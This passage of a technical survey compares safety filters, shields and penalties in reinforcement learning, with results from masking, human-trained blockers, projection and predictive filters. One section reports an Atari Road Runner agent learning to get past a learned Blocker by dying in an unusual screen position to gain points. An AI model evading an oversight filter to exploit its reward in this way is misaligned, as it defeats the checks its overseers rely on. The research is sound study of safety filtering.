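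They trained PPO for 500,000 steps with four random seeds in each condition. One version used the mask correctly. Another drew actions from the masked probabilities but computed the gradient from the original ones. The rest had no mask and received a penalty of 0, 0.01, 0.1 or 1 for each invalid command. The table gives the average final return and, in brackets, the share of training the agent needed to reach a return of 40, which counted as solving the task.

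| Map | Correct mask | Mask with original probabilities in the gradient | Best of the four penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 40 (8.7%) | 59.6 (11.7%) | 40 (14.3%) |
| 10 × 10 | 40 (11.1%) | 40 (14.0%) | 0.5 (never) |
| 16 × 16 | 40 (11.5%) | 40 (30.6%) | 1 (never) |
| 24 × 24 | 40 (18.4%) | 38.5 (49.1%) | 0.5 (never) |

The game discards invalid commands, so training with a penalty of 0 resembles using a filter whose fallback is to do nothing. On the largest map, the agent trained this way selected an invalid square about 198 times per episode, out of at most 200 steps. It could in principle have learned the task, since every valid command was available, but it hardly ever issued one. The convergence theorems do not rule out such slow exploration. With a mask, the agent found its first reward within the first 0.1% of training time on every map.

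Larger penalties mostly stopped the invalid commands without teaching the agent to harvest. Even on the smallest map, an agent trained with a penalty of 1 issued almost no invalid commands but had a final return of 0. With a penalty of 0.01, the agent solved that map, but no penalty worked on the larger maps.

The wrong gradient caused subtler damage. On the smallest map, the agent trained with it earned the highest return, because it learned to cross the map and harvest extra resources. But the time it needed rose steeply with map size. Its policy also changed far more between updates than in any other condition, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. PPO limits the size of each update to keep training stable, so such large changes are a warning sign even when the final return is good. Larger maps have more blocked actions, so errors in the gradient affect more logits. This may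 explain why the time rose with map size, but the experiment did not isolate the cause.

An invalid command in μRTS is useless but not dangerous. Pranger and Könighofer tested masks that block dangerous actions, using Tempestpy, their Python library for building shields and connecting them to standard learning software. The user supplies a model, a safety rule and a threshold. The library calculates the risks once before training, then passes a mask to the learner at every step. For MiniGridSafe, a set of grid worlds, it generates the model automatically.

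The experiments compared PPO with and without masks, averaging results over five runs. In one task, the agent crossed slippery tiles beside lava, with a 0.1 probability of slipping at each step. Shields with thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 both led to high reward early in training, with few falls. The unshielded agent eventually earned a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava. In a second task, an opponent patrolled the grid, and the shield guarded against its most harmful possible moves. The shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal, while the unshielded agent's reward stayed low throughout.

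Both experiments used the pre-shield, so they do not test the bias that Pranger and Könighofer expect from corrections. They also used small grids. The library lists every state when it calculates the risks, which limits the size of the models it can handle.

### A person and a classifier as the filter

Many environments have no usable model, so *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) used human judgement instead. A person watched an agent play an Atari game for about four and a half hours, blocked every action that would cause a catastrophe, and substituted a safe one. The agent received a penalty for each blocked action. The researchers then trained a neural network, the Blocker, to imitate the person's decisions, and it took over for the remaining 12 to 24 hours of training.

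The researchers chose a catastrophe for each game. In Pong, it was moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen, and the filter replaced any such move with "up". In Space Invaders, it was shooting one's own defensive barriers, and the filter removed the "fire" part of the action. In Road Runner, it was dying on the first level, and the agent had to choose again until the Blocker accepted an action. A person could prevent all of these at the last moment without being good at the game.

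Without oversight, the agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. Oversight reduced this to zero in Pong and Space Invaders, and the agents still learned to play well. Saunders and colleagues did not find that blocking made learning harder, though they recognised that it might, because frequent blocking changes the rules of the game from the learner's point of view. The filtered agents appeared to improve faster than agents that received large penalties but were free to cause catastrophes, and they earned much more reward overall.

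The agents trained with penalties alone never stopped causing catastrophes. In Pong, the main reason was catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses what it learned earlier while training on new data. Even after an agent had mastered the game, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action fluctuated between one in a billion and 0.3. The filtered agent had the same problem and attempted about 0.012 catastrophes per episode. Removing the randomness from its choices did not stop the attempts while it was still learning. They stopped only when the researchers also froze the network. The instability here came from the learning algorithm, and the filter prevented the resulting harm.

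The Road Runner experiment showed that an agent can find a way around a learned filter. In this game, an agent can earn extra points by dying at the right moment, because it then repeats part of the first level, where points are easier to get. The first version of the Blocker prevented this for a long time. But after 16 million frames, the agent learned to run along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the Coyote to kill it. The Blocker apparently failed to detect the danger in this unusual position, and the death rate rose almost to that of an agent without oversight.

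The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting labels among the 20,000 training frames and retrained the Blocker. The average death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, compared with 0.005 without oversight. The learner had been working as intended, trying many actions and repeating those that earned more. When the reward favours an unsafe action, this process also finds the filter's mistakes, so a low error rate early in training is weak evidence of a low error rate later.

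The other obstacle is the amount of human time required. In Pong, the person needed 0.8 seconds per frame and had to see 120 attempted catastrophes. These occurred about once in 166 frames, so the total comes to about 4.4 hours (0.8 × 166 × 120 seconds). An agent that had already learned to avoid the danger would attempt a catastrophe only about once in 100,000 frames, so collecting 120 examples would take about 110 days. Saunders and colleagues estimate that Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms and ledges, would need at least a year of supervision.

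### Shields from estimated probabilities

A designer who knows roughly how an environment works but not its exact transition probabilities can estimate them from data. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) do this before training starts. They sample every action in every state, calculate a range for each probability, and build a shield that is safe for the worst values within those ranges. The shield then stays fixed while PPO trains.

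The shield must be more cautious when it has less data. If an action has never led to a fall in 10 trials, a standard 95% confidence interval still includes a true risk of up to 31%. After 1,000 trials without a fall, the upper limit is 0.37%. The shield needs wider intervals than these, because all of them must be correct at once with 95% confidence.

This shield also tracks a risk budget, so the agent cannot keep taking the same small risk indefinitely. At each step, the agent decides how to divide its remaining budget among the possible next states, and the worst-case average must not exceed that remaining budget. In the earlier example of a coin toss between two rooms, an agent with a budget of 5% can assign 10% to the left room and nothing to the right, or the reverse. The designer does not have to decide in advance which risky action to allow.

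Hamel-De le Court and colleagues proved that, if the true probabilities lie within the estimated ranges, every policy the shield permits meets the safety requirement. They also bounded the gap between the best permitted policy and the best safe one, and under certain conditions this gap shrinks as the ranges narrow. They did not prove that PPO will find the best permitted policy.

The experiments used two versions each of three tasks (media streaming, a grid world with bombs, and Pacman), with three random seeds. With few samples, the shields kept the agents safe but reduced their reward, and in one version of Pacman the ranges were too wide to build a shield. With many samples, the agents' reward came close to what they earned with a shield built from the true probabilities. Agents whose shields used single best estimates instead of ranges often earned high rewards but frequently missed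 the safety target when data were scarce. The safety measurements are coarse because each evaluation used only 15 episodes.

This approach requires trying every action in every state beforehand, including the unsafe ones. In a simulator that only takes computing time, but on a real machine it would mean taking the unsafe actions the shield is meant to prevent.

### Shields that change during training

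*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) avoids this separate stage by estimating the probabilities while the agent learns. The method assumes that the designer knows which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. After every 1,000 episodes of Q-learning, the program updates its estimates and builds a new shield.

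Each new shield changes the decision problem, so the convergence theorem for a fixed filter applies only once the shield stops changing. Suppose a room has one exit worth 1 and another worth 10, and the first shield blocks the better exit. With a discount factor of 0.9, entering the room is worth 0.9. If a later shield opens the better exit, entering becomes worth 9. The agent must first learn the better exit's value. After that, at the learning rate of 0.1 that Brorholt and colleagues used, each update moves the estimate for entering the room a tenth of the way to 9, so covering 90% of the difference takes 22 updates. The change then has to spread to the states that lead to the room. If a new shield instead blocks an exit that the agent has been using, the return can fall at once.

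Brorholt and colleagues observed this effect in three of their five tasks, averaged over 100 runs. Reward fell after the first revision, at 1,000 episodes, and recovered as the policy adapted. They explain that the agent "effectively experiences a different environment". The first revision had the largest effect because the initial shield had no data, so it classified nearly every action as too risky and allowed only the least risky ones.

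They also varied how often the shield changed. The table shows the final reward, with the probability of an unsafe episode in brackets, for the three tasks in which the reward varied most. In the first, an ant must get past a predator; in the second, the agent walks between holes; and in the third, it visits checkpoints near a gravity well.

| Episodes between revisions | Ant and predator | Holes | Gravity well |
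|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | −10.74 (9.7%) | 78.71 (5.4%) | −2.32 (0.0%) |
| 1,000 | 5.27 (4.5%) | 57.05 (3.6%) | 8.27 (3.9%) |
| 2,000 | 6.06 (4.0%) | 57.93 (3.6%) | 12.92 (8.2%) |

Reward was much lower with frequent revision in two tasks and higher in the other, so no single schedule is best for every task. The comparison also mixes two effects, because a shield revised after 250 episodes gives the learner less time to adapt and relies on less data.

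More data may not correct a cautious shield, because if the shield blocks an action whose risk is uncertain, the agent never tries it and the uncertainty remains. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the agent ignore the shield on the 5% of steps when it explores at random. When they restricted these steps to allowed actions, the agent eventually stopped exploring once the shield had found one acceptable route, and it missed better routes in the ant and gravity tasks. However, an agent that ignores the shield sometimes takes the unsafe actions that the shield is meant to block.

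An optimistic shield is another way to keep exploring. If the estimated risk lies between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%, a cautious shield blocks the action, while an optimistic one allows it until the data show that it is too dangerous. The estimates approach the true probabilities if the agent tries every transition often enough, but Brorholt and colleagues don't prove that it will, or that the policy and the shield will converge together.

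How far ahead the shield looks can matter more than how often it changes. In a task with a safe road and a more rewarding but risky one, each 100 steps long, shields that looked at most 75 steps ahead let the agent take the risky road. Its reward was 9.57 and 40.1% of its episodes were unsafe, the same as without a shield. With a lookahead of 100 steps or more, the agent took the safe road, its reward was 5.12, and no episodes were unsafe.

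## Simulated control experiments: projection, replacement and penalties

When actions are continuous, as with motor torques, a filter cannot remove the unsafe ones from a short list, so it usually projects or replaces them. In simulations, as the gradient analysis predicts, filtering hurts a deterministic policy most when the projection is the policy's last layer. A filter in the environment seldom slows learning in simulations, and a correction penalty weighted too heavily can lower the return more than action aliasing does.

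### Training with and without a filter

Oh and colleagues tested their optimality theorem on a simulated car from Safety-Gymnasium. The action is the torque on each of the car's two driven wheels. In the Goal task, the car has to reach a fixed target inside a square wall that also encloses four pillars. It earns reward for getting closer to the target and a bonus for arriving. In the Circle task, it earns more the faster it drives round a circle and the closer it keeps to the line. Hitting a pillar or crossing the wall is a violation.

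The car's sensors give 40 readings in Circle and 72 in Goal, far too many for an exact calculation of Ω*. Oh and colleagues therefore began by training a fallback policy to keep the car safe, over two million simulated steps, together with a value function that estimates how safe a state is. They built two filters from these:

- The rollout-based filter simulates the proposed action and then up to 100 steps of the fallback policy. If the car can come to a stop without a violation, the filter lets the proposal through. Otherwise it executes the fallback action. A stationary car can stay safe for ever, so this check is sound.
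- The value-based filter executes the fallback action whenever the learned value function rates the situation as unsafe. Errors in the neural network let some unsafe actions through.

Both filters are part of the environment, and both replace unsafe actions instead of projecting them. The learner was soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy algorithm with a stochastic policy and an entropy bonus. Oh and colleagues also trained an unfiltered SAC, whose episodes ended at any violation, and constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which keeps the average cost within a set limit. They ran each method with five seeds, for 100,000 steps on Goal and 150,000 on Circle.

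The rollout-based filter allowed no violations in either task. There were some with the value-based filter, but fewer than with unfiltered SAC or CPO. All three versions of SAC converged within the step limit and varied little between seeds, while CPO took much longer and varied more. On Goal, the filtered agents reached about the same return as unfiltered SAC. On Circle, the agent with the rollout-based filter learned much faster than the others and ended with a higher return.

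Oh and colleagues attribute the difference between the tasks to how often seeking reward makes the car crash. On Circle, a car that drives faster to earn more reward is more likely to hit the wall. The filter stops these crashes, so more of the training data come from useful driving. On Goal, the shortest path often misses the pillars and the wall, so there are fewer crashes to prevent.

A filter cannot raise the best attainable return, since unfiltered SAC could have driven exactly as the filtered car did and earned the same reward. Its lower return on Circle must therefore come from poorer learning. The comparison leaves out the training of the filter's fallback policy, which took 13 to 20 times as many steps as the task itself. An engineer could reuse the filter for many tasks, because it remains valid as long as the car and the obstacles stay the same.

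Krasowski and colleagues had found much the same in simulations published in 2023. They used two balancing tasks, a pendulum and a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane, with five algorithms and ten seeds for each. Filtered agents converged at least as fast as unfiltered ones and received more reward at the start of training. The unfiltered agents still broke the safety limits after converging. Krasowski and colleagues suggest that a smaller set of actions is quicker to explore, although an unfiltered agent may sometimes learn more about the system from its unsafe actions.

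In *Benchmarking Actor-Critic Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Robotics Control with Action Constraints*, Kasaura, Miura and colleagues (2023) trained a two-joint robot arm to reach a target, using ten seeds. The joint torques, a₁ and a₂, normally each lie between −1 and 1. One of the added limits requires a₁² + a₂² ≤ 0.05, which leaves 3.9% of the possible torque pairs. They used TD3, an off-policy algorithm that has a deterministic policy and relies on the lower of two critics' estimates. The average return was 17.57 without the added limit and 17.81 with projection in the environment. Adding a correction penalty raised it to 19.70.

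Here too, the agent without the limit could have used the same small torques, so blocking 96% of the limited agent's actions appears to have helped it learn. But Kasaura and colleagues scored the best policy from each run rather than the last, so their figures would not show whether a run peaked and then collapsed.

### The filter in the environment or in the policy

The most direct test of the gradient analysis is a set of experiments that Markgraf and colleagues published in March 2026. They used four tasks:

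- **Pendulum:** keep a pendulum upright with one motor.
- **Quadrotor:** hover at a point in a vertical plane with two thrusts, despite random disturbances.
- **Navigation:** steer a small robot to a goal past three obstacles, at least one of which always blocks the direct route.
- **Energy management:** run a building's battery and heat pump so that electricity is cheap and the indoor temperature stays near a target.

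Markgraf and colleagues chose TD3 for its deterministic policy and A2C for its stochastic one. They tuned each algorithm's settings without a filter, then kept them fixed. They trained every version seven times and tested each policy with ten random seeds. For the remedies, they tried penalty weights of 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 2.

Markgraf and colleagues found that several TD3 runs failed to converge on the quadrotor, navigation and energy tasks when the filter was in the policy, but none failed when it was in the environment. The table gives TD3's average return for each version. Returns closer to zero are better, and the numbers in brackets are the returns with the best of the four weights.

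| Task | Environment, no penalty | Environment, correction penalty | Policy, no remedy | Policy, distance term | Policy, penalty critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.52 | −13.23 (0.1) | −10.52 | −8.06 (0.1) | −7.47 (2) |
| Quadrotor | −49.43 | −42.81 (2) | −66.34 | −49.34 (2) | −44.34 (2) |
| Navigation | −34.20 | −32.73 (0.5) | −51.33 | −26.10 (0.5) | −31.02 (0.5) |
| Energy | −16.11 | −18.71 (0.1) | −26.45 | −13.57 (1) | −12.59 (2) |

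Without a remedy, putting the filter in the policy worked slightly better than putting it in the environment on the pendulum, but much worse on the other three tasks. This fits the theory, since errors in a learned critic can reduce the effect of aliasing only when the filter is in the environment.

The distance term and the penalty critic both reduced the failures, and in every task the better of the two recovered the lost return. In statistical tests, at least one of them always matched or beat the filter in the environment with a penalty. Some of the gains may be due to chance, because the table shows the best of four weights, which favours the remedies over versions with only one setting. The returns also vary widely, with a standard deviation of about 20 for most versions on the navigation task.

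These failures do not occur in every system. Kasaura and colleagues also compared the two placements on simulated walking and running robots with limits on joint power or torque. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, TD3's average return was 7,053 with the filter in the policy and 5,826 with the filter in the environment. On Walker2d, which has two legs and an upright body, TD3 did better with the filter in the environment, averaging 3,409 against 2,837. On the one-legged Hopper, the returns were almost equal. Training with the filter in the policy was so slow that these runs used a much smaller batch of records per update than usual, which may have affected the results.

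For A2C, Markgraf and colleagues had proved that the placement makes no difference, and without a remedy the two versions' returns matched to two decimal places in all four tasks. But A2C learned poorly on the pendulum in both set-ups, averaging −177.09 with about 170 filter corrections per episode, a problem that an experiment comparing only the two placements would have missed. Adding the distance term raised the return to −7.06. The correction penalty also helped, but only with the right weight.

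Markgraf and colleagues compare filtered agents only with each other, so their results show which arrangement learns better with a filter, but not whether an unfiltered agent would have learned better still.

### Choosing the weight of the penalty

The table below shows Markgraf and colleagues' results when they placed the filter in the environment and added a correction penalty to the reward. A weight of 0 means no penalty.

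| Algorithm and task | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3, pendulum | −11.52 | −13.23 | −29.34 | −23.26 | −45.48 |
| TD3, quadrotor | −49.43 | −49.75 | −43.76 | −43.33 | −42.81 |
| TD3, navigation | −34.20 | −34.16 | −32.73 | −39.12 | −48.09 |
| TD3, energy | −16.11 | −18.71 | −20.02 | −23.06 | −20.90 |
| A2C, pendulum | −177.09 | −32.90 | −24.58 | −114.15 | −156.37 |
| A2C, quadrotor | −66.09 | −50.46 | −52.75 | −50.29 | −51.52 |
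| A2C, navigation | −19.46 | −22.04 | −41.33 | −50.22 | −56.06 |
| A2C, energy | −14.14 | −14.12 | −13.90 | −13.69 | −13.38 |

No single penalty weight suits every task. A weight of 2 was the best choice for TD3 on the quadrotor and the worst on the pendulum, where it made the return about four times as negative. For A2C on the pendulum, a weight of 0.5 greatly improved a poorly performing agent, but most of that improvement disappeared at a weight of 2. On the navigation task, every weight made A2C worse.

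The number of corrections helps to explain some of these results. On the quadrotor, the filter corrected TD3 194 times per episode. With a penalty weight of 2, this fell to 46 and the return improved. On the pendulum, the filter corrected the unpenalised policy only once in a hundred episodes, so there were almost no corrections for a penalty to reduce. The size of the penalty relative to the reward may also matter. Leaning at 0.2 radians reduces the pendulum's reward by only 0.04 per step, while a correction of one unit reduces it by 2 at the highest weight, as much as 50 steps at that angle.

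On the energy task, adding the penalty to TD3 cut the average number of corrections from 17 per episode to 0.4 at a weight of 0.5 and to zero at higher weights, but the return was lower than the unpenalised agent's at every weight. An engineer might accept the lower return if the filter will be removed after training, but if the filter stays, the penalty only raises expenses or reduces comfort.

In the navigation task, corrections surprisingly increased as the penalty weight rose from 0 to 2, from 84 to 97 per episode for TD3 and from 57 to 100 for A2C. The penalty depends on the squared size of each correction, so a policy can reduce it by making many small unsafe proposals instead of a few large ones. At a weight of 1, a hundred corrections of 0.1 incur a total penalty of 1, while ten corrections of 1 incur a penalty of 10. This may explain the increase, but Markgraf and colleagues do not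 report the sizes of the corrections.

The most effective remedy depends on whether the best actions lie at the limit, as the gradient analysis suggested. On the pendulum and quadrotor, the target state lies well inside the safe region, so a push away from the limit usually helps. TD3 on the pendulum is an exception, because the penalty did harm there.

On the pendulum, return was less sensitive to the weight of the distance term. TD3's return stayed between −8.06 and −8.77 across all four weights, and A2C's between −7.06 and −8.02. The penalty critic's weight needs more careful tuning, because on the quadrotor only the higher weights gave stable training and fewer corrections.

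Kasaura and colleagues found that a penalty usually helped TD3 when the filter was part of the environment. Under one limit on Walker2d, it raised the return from 4,460 to 4,898. With SAC, it lowered the return from 18.78 to 15.82 under one limit on the robot arm. Krasowski and colleagues got better results by deducting a constant from the reward for each unsafe proposal. Averaged over their five algorithms, the agents with this penalty earned more reward than the unfiltered ones and needed the fewest corrections. They warn that a penalty may need more careful tuning on other tasks, or may fail altogether if the agent finds a way to exploit it.

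### Executed actions and the missing gradient

Kasaura and colleagues also measured the harm from training the critic on executed actions but updating the policy using the critic's gradient at the unsafe proposed actions, a mistake identified in the gradient analysis.

With the tight limit on the robot arm, this version of TD3 averaged −4.65, compared with 17.81 when the critic learned from proposed actions. Under one pair of limits on Walker2d, it averaged 856, compared with 3,959. Under several looser limits on the arm, the two versions did equally well, probably because the policy proposed few unsafe actions. Earlier researchers had used the faulty version as their baseline, so anyone who compared a new method with it could have concluded that the filter itself caused the low scores.

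Lin, Hung and colleagues (2021), in *Escaping from Zero Gradient*, train the critic on executed actions but avoid both this mismatch and the gradient through the projection. As Kasaura and colleagues describe it, each update has four steps:

1. Project the policy's proposal, and take the critic's slope at the executed action.
2. Find the safe action that lies furthest in the direction of that slope.
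3. Move a small fraction of the way from the executed action towards that safe action. The result is the target.
4. Train the policy to output the target.

In the running example, the safe set is u1 ≤ 1, both numbers lie between −5 and 5, and the policy proposes (3, 0). The filter executes (1, 0), where the slope is (−1, 4). The safe action furthest in that direction is (−5, 5). The target is 5% of the way from (1, 0) to that action, which is (0.7, 0.25). The policy therefore learns to lower u1 from 3 to below the limit, which it could not learn from the gradient through the projection.

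Kasaura and colleagues tested this method with TD3's refinements added. On the robot arm, it had the best or joint best return of all the TD3 versions under five of the six added limits. It did worse on larger robots. On HalfCheetah with a power limit, its return averaged 6,213, compared with 8,255 for plain projection in the environment. On Hopper with two limits, it averaged 1,785, compared with 3,179 for plain projection. Restoring the missing gradient is evidently not enough if other parts of the method are poorly suited to the task.

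The filter can also pull a proposal straight towards a central point of the safe set until it becomes safe, instead of projecting it to the nearest safe action. If the centre is (−2, 0), this turns (3, 2) into (1, 1.2), where projection would give (1, 2). Unsafe proposals in the same direction from the centre still become the same action. Radial squashing removes this aliasing by shrinking every proposal towards the centre. It turns (3, 0) into about (0.79, 0) and (5, 0) into about (0.94, 0), but it also changes safe proposals, such as (0, 0), which becomes about (−0.25, 0).

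Both methods matched or beat the filter in the policy in most TD3 experiments and took much less time to compute. Squashing was less reliable with SAC. Under a state-dependent limit on the robot arm, it averaged −2.26, while plain projection in the environment averaged 18.19. Kasaura and colleagues could not explain the failure. They recommend starting with SAC and projection in the environment, which was simple to build and among the three best methods under most limits.

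### Replacement, projection and masking compared

Krasowski and colleagues compared projection, replacement and masking, using the same set of safe states for each. Their replacement filter drew a random safe action, and their mask rescaled the policy's output. Averaged over the five algorithms, replacement earned the most reward on the quadrotor and needed the fewest corrections. When the algorithm recorded the proposed action without a penalty, projection did much worse than replacement.

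This is hard to explain by aliasing alone, because replacement causes more of it than projection does. But random replacement can also make unsafe proposals less attractive. Suppose the action u is a number between −5 and 5, actions up to 1 are safe, and the reward is −(u − 0.5)². With projection, every unsafe proposal earns −0.25, the same as a proposal at the limit. With random replacement, an unsafe proposal earns −9.25 on average. This sharp drop in reward past the limit gives the agent a reason to stay inside it, much as a penalty would. Random replacement also supplies data from all over the safe set.

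Krasowski and colleagues report two further problems with projection. An action on the edge of the safe set often leaves few safe actions at the next step, so several unsafe proposals in a row can leave the agent with almost no choices. Small rounding errors can also leave the optimisation problem with no solution, in which case the filter needs a fallback. They recommend against projection unless the engineer already has a suitable projection filter.

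Recording the executed action helped with projection but hurt with replacement. Krasowski and colleagues suggest that replacement changes actions more, so the executed action is less likely to be one the policy would have chosen. The harm was clearest with PPO, which is on-policy.

They prefer replacement, but that doesn't settle which replacement to use. Random draws and a fixed fallback with a penalty both did well in their experiments. They also cite a study of energy systems by Ceusters and colleagues (2023), in which a fixed fallback performed better than random draws.

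Masking by rescaling worked well on the pendulum and gave mixed results on the quadrotor. Rescaling can exclude safe actions, so the quadrotor results are weak evidence against masking in general. *Excluding the Irrelevant* (2024), by Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues, developed continuous masking further. Markgraf and colleagues class this work with methods that sample from within the safe set. They explain that these methods often need an efficient way to compute the set's centre or boundary. Projection can instead work directly with the constraints.

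### Computing time

Placing the filter in the policy also makes training slower. The computer solves one projection problem for each step the agent takes when the filter is in the environment. If the filter is in the policy, it must also solve and differentiate one for every record in the batch at each policy update.

Markgraf and colleagues timed 10,000 steps of TD3 on the same processor. Training with the filter in the policy took 3.6 times as long as with the filter in the environment on the navigation task, 6.0 times on the pendulum, 12.0 times on the quadrotor and 12.3 times on the energy task. The navigation filter only has to check that an action lies in a given set, while the other three solve a larger problem because they must check that every possible next state, under any disturbance, lies inside the safe region.

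Adding a correction penalty to the environment version did not measurably increase its training time. Adding the remedies to the policy version left its training time about the same. If training takes an hour with the filter in the environment, getting the better return on the energy task takes about twelve hours. Markgraf and colleagues expect faster software for differentiating optimisation problems to reduce this difference.

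### Results by study

| Study | Correction | Algorithm | Effect on convergence | Effect on final return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oh and colleagues | Replacement, rollout-based filter | SAC | Much faster than unfiltered on Circle, little change on Goal | Higher on Circle, about equal on Goal |
| Oh and colleagues | Replacement, value-based filter | SAC | Converged within the step limit | About equal to unfiltered |
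| Krasowski and colleagues | Replacement, projection and masking | TD3, SAC, PPO, deep Q-learning | As fast as unfiltered or faster | Replacement best on average; a penalty improved replacement and projection |
| Kasaura and colleagues | Projection in the environment | TD3, SAC | No count of failed runs | Among the best, usually better with a penalty for TD3 |
| Kasaura and colleagues | Projection in the policy | TD3 | No count of failed runs | Higher on HalfCheetah, lower on Walker2d than in the environment |
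| Markgraf and colleagues | Projection in the environment | TD3 | No convergence failures | Higher than in the policy on three of four tasks |
| Markgraf and colleagues | Projection in the policy | TD3 | Several failed runs, mitigated by the remedies | Low on three tasks without a remedy, competitive with one |
| Markgraf and colleagues | Projection in either place | A2C | Identical in both places | Very low on the pendulum without a remedy |

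### Few runs, small systems and known models

Five to ten runs per version are enough to reveal frequent failures but not rare ones. If seven runs all converge, a standard 95% confidence interval includes failure rates up to 41%. Pooling the 28 TD3 runs that had the filter in the environment lowers this upper limit to 12%, but only if all four tasks have the same failure rate. These experiments could easily have missed a failure rate of 10%, which would matter to an engineer planning a single expensive run.

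The systems are also small. Neither Markgraf and colleagues nor Krasowski and colleagues used a task with more than six state variables. Kasaura and colleagues used robots with up to six joints, but their filters enforced limits on power and torque at each moment and did not check whether the robot could stay safe later. Krasowski and colleagues argue that their results should apply to real machines, because engineers often control a complex system through a simplified model and treat whatever the model leaves out as a bounded disturbance. They acknowledge that one step in building their filters requires too much computation for larger systems.

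In most of these experiments, the filter's model was correct by design. Markgraf and colleagues chose the bounded set from which they drew the quadrotor's disturbances. The rollout-based filter from Oh and colleagues predicted the car's motion using the same simulator the car drove in. A real car may have worn tyres or drive on wet roads, which the filter's model might not include.

The experiment with the value-based filter comes closest to testing an imperfect filter. Although the filter made mistakes, the agent learned as well as the unfiltered one. But Oh and colleagues tried several safety thresholds and kept the one with the highest return and the fewest violations, and on a real machine that search would itself cause violations.

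## Oscillation at the edge of the safe region: simulations and drone flights

Most of the simulated agents converged behind a filter, but even after learning has finished, the executed action can switch rapidly between the policy's choice and the filter's correction, which is called chattering. This happens within seconds, while the policy stays fixed, so a learning curve may not show it.

### How the cycle starts and how to measure it

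Suppose a drone flies along a line towards a wall and must not pass the 1-metre mark. The policy always proposes flying forward at 0.5 metres per second. Each command lasts a tenth of a second, and the drone follows it exactly. The filter passes the proposal if the drone's next position would be within the limit. Otherwise it makes the drone retreat at the same speed.

| Time (s) | Position (m) | Proposed speed (m/s) | Executed speed (m/s) |
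|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.90 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| 0.2 | 1.00 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| 0.4 | 1.00 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | +0.5 | +0.5 |

At 0.2 seconds, another step forward would take the drone to 1.05 metres, so the filter sends it back to 0.95. From there a step forward is safe again, so the filter allows it. The drone never crosses the limit, but its command then reverses every tenth of a second.

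Projection would set this drone's speed to 0 at the limit, so it would hover there. But real machines have momentum, and a filter that allows for errors in its model may push them back further than necessary. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues found chattering with a projecting filter even in simulations of a pole balanced on a cart, where the filter's model was very accurate.

They measure chattering by the norm of the rate of change of the inputs:

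‖Δu‖ = √( Σ ‖(uₖ − uₖ₋₁)/δt‖² )

Here uₖ is the command executed at step k and δt is the length of a step. In the table, the command reverses four times, changing by 1 metre per second in a tenth of a second each time. That is a rate of 10, so the norm is √(4 × 10²) = 20. If the drone had stopped at the limit and hovered, the command would have changed only once, from 0.5 to 0, and the norm would have been 5.

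The norm grows with the length of the flight and depends on the time step and the units of the command, so it is only useful for comparisons within one experiment. It also includes fast changes that the task requires. Comparing it with the norm for an unfiltered flight along the same path shows how much of the total the filter added.

### The predictive safety filter and its guarantee

The drone's filter is a predictive safety filter, a design that Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, proposed as a layer between a machine and any reinforcement-learning algorithm. In the version that Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues used, the filter repeats these steps each time the policy proposes a command:

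1. It searches for a sequence of H commands, the first of which is as close as possible to the proposal.
2. It predicts the range of states to which the sequence could lead, using a model of the machine and a bound on the model's error. No state in this range may break a limit.
3. It requires the whole range at the end of the sequence to lie in a terminal region, where a simple backup controller can keep the machine safe for ever.
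4. It executes only the first command, then plans again from the new state.

The filter passes a proposal unchanged if some safe plan can begin with it. Once the filter has found one safe plan, it can always find another. If it executes the first command of a ten-command plan, the other nine still lead to the terminal region, and the backup controller can supply a tenth that keeps the machine there. The engineer therefore doesn't have to compute Ω* in advance, but the filter has to solve a planning problem at every step.

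This argument fails if the model's error exceeds the bound. Suppose the position limit is 1 metre and the error bound is 2 centimetres. The filter passes a command with a predicted position of 0.97 metres, because the true position should be at most 0.99 metres. If rapid switching raises the error to 4 centimetres, the drone may reach 1.01 metres.

Engineers usually estimate the bound from test flights. For one set of experiments, Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues sent commands that varied in smooth waves of different sizes and frequencies, and recorded the largest prediction error. The chattering a filter causes can weaken its own guarantee, because a command that reverses every few hundredths of a second may cause motion that such tests never produced.

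In the later study of filtering during training, the largest error recorded for the real drone was 0.1267. The researchers set the bound lower, at 0.0515, which is three standard deviations above the mean, because the data contained many outliers. This makes the filter less cautious, but the formal guarantee then doesn't strictly apply to the flights. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, warn that even small deviations from the model can make a predictive filter fail. They add a second planning problem with softened limits, which always has a solution and guides the machine back to states where the original filter works.

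### Spreading corrections over several steps

The standard predictive filter minimises only the correction to the current command, ‖π(xₖ) − u₀‖², where π(xₖ) is the proposal and u₀ is the first command in the plan. It has no reason to slow the drone early, so it may let the drone rush up to the limit and then brake hard. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues instead minimise a weighted sum of corrections over M steps:

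J = Σ w(j) ‖π(xⱼ) − uⱼ‖², for j = 0 to M − 1

The weight in the experiments is w(j) = 0.85ʲ, so later corrections count for less. The filter estimates what the policy will propose at later steps by running the policy on a model of the drone. This works for a neural network, but not for a human pilot, whom the filter cannot query in advance.

Suppose the drone will stay safe only if the filter lowers its commands by a total of 3 units over the next three steps. The filter could wait and make corrections of 0, 0 and 3, or spread them out as 1, 1 and 1. The one-step filter waits because that makes its first correction zero. With M = 3, the filter minimises the sum of all three squared corrections, weighted by 1, 0.85 and 0.7225. This sum is 0.7225 × 9 = 6.5 for waiting and 1 + 0.85 + 0.7225 = 2.6 for spreading the corrections, so the filter starts slowing the drone immediately.

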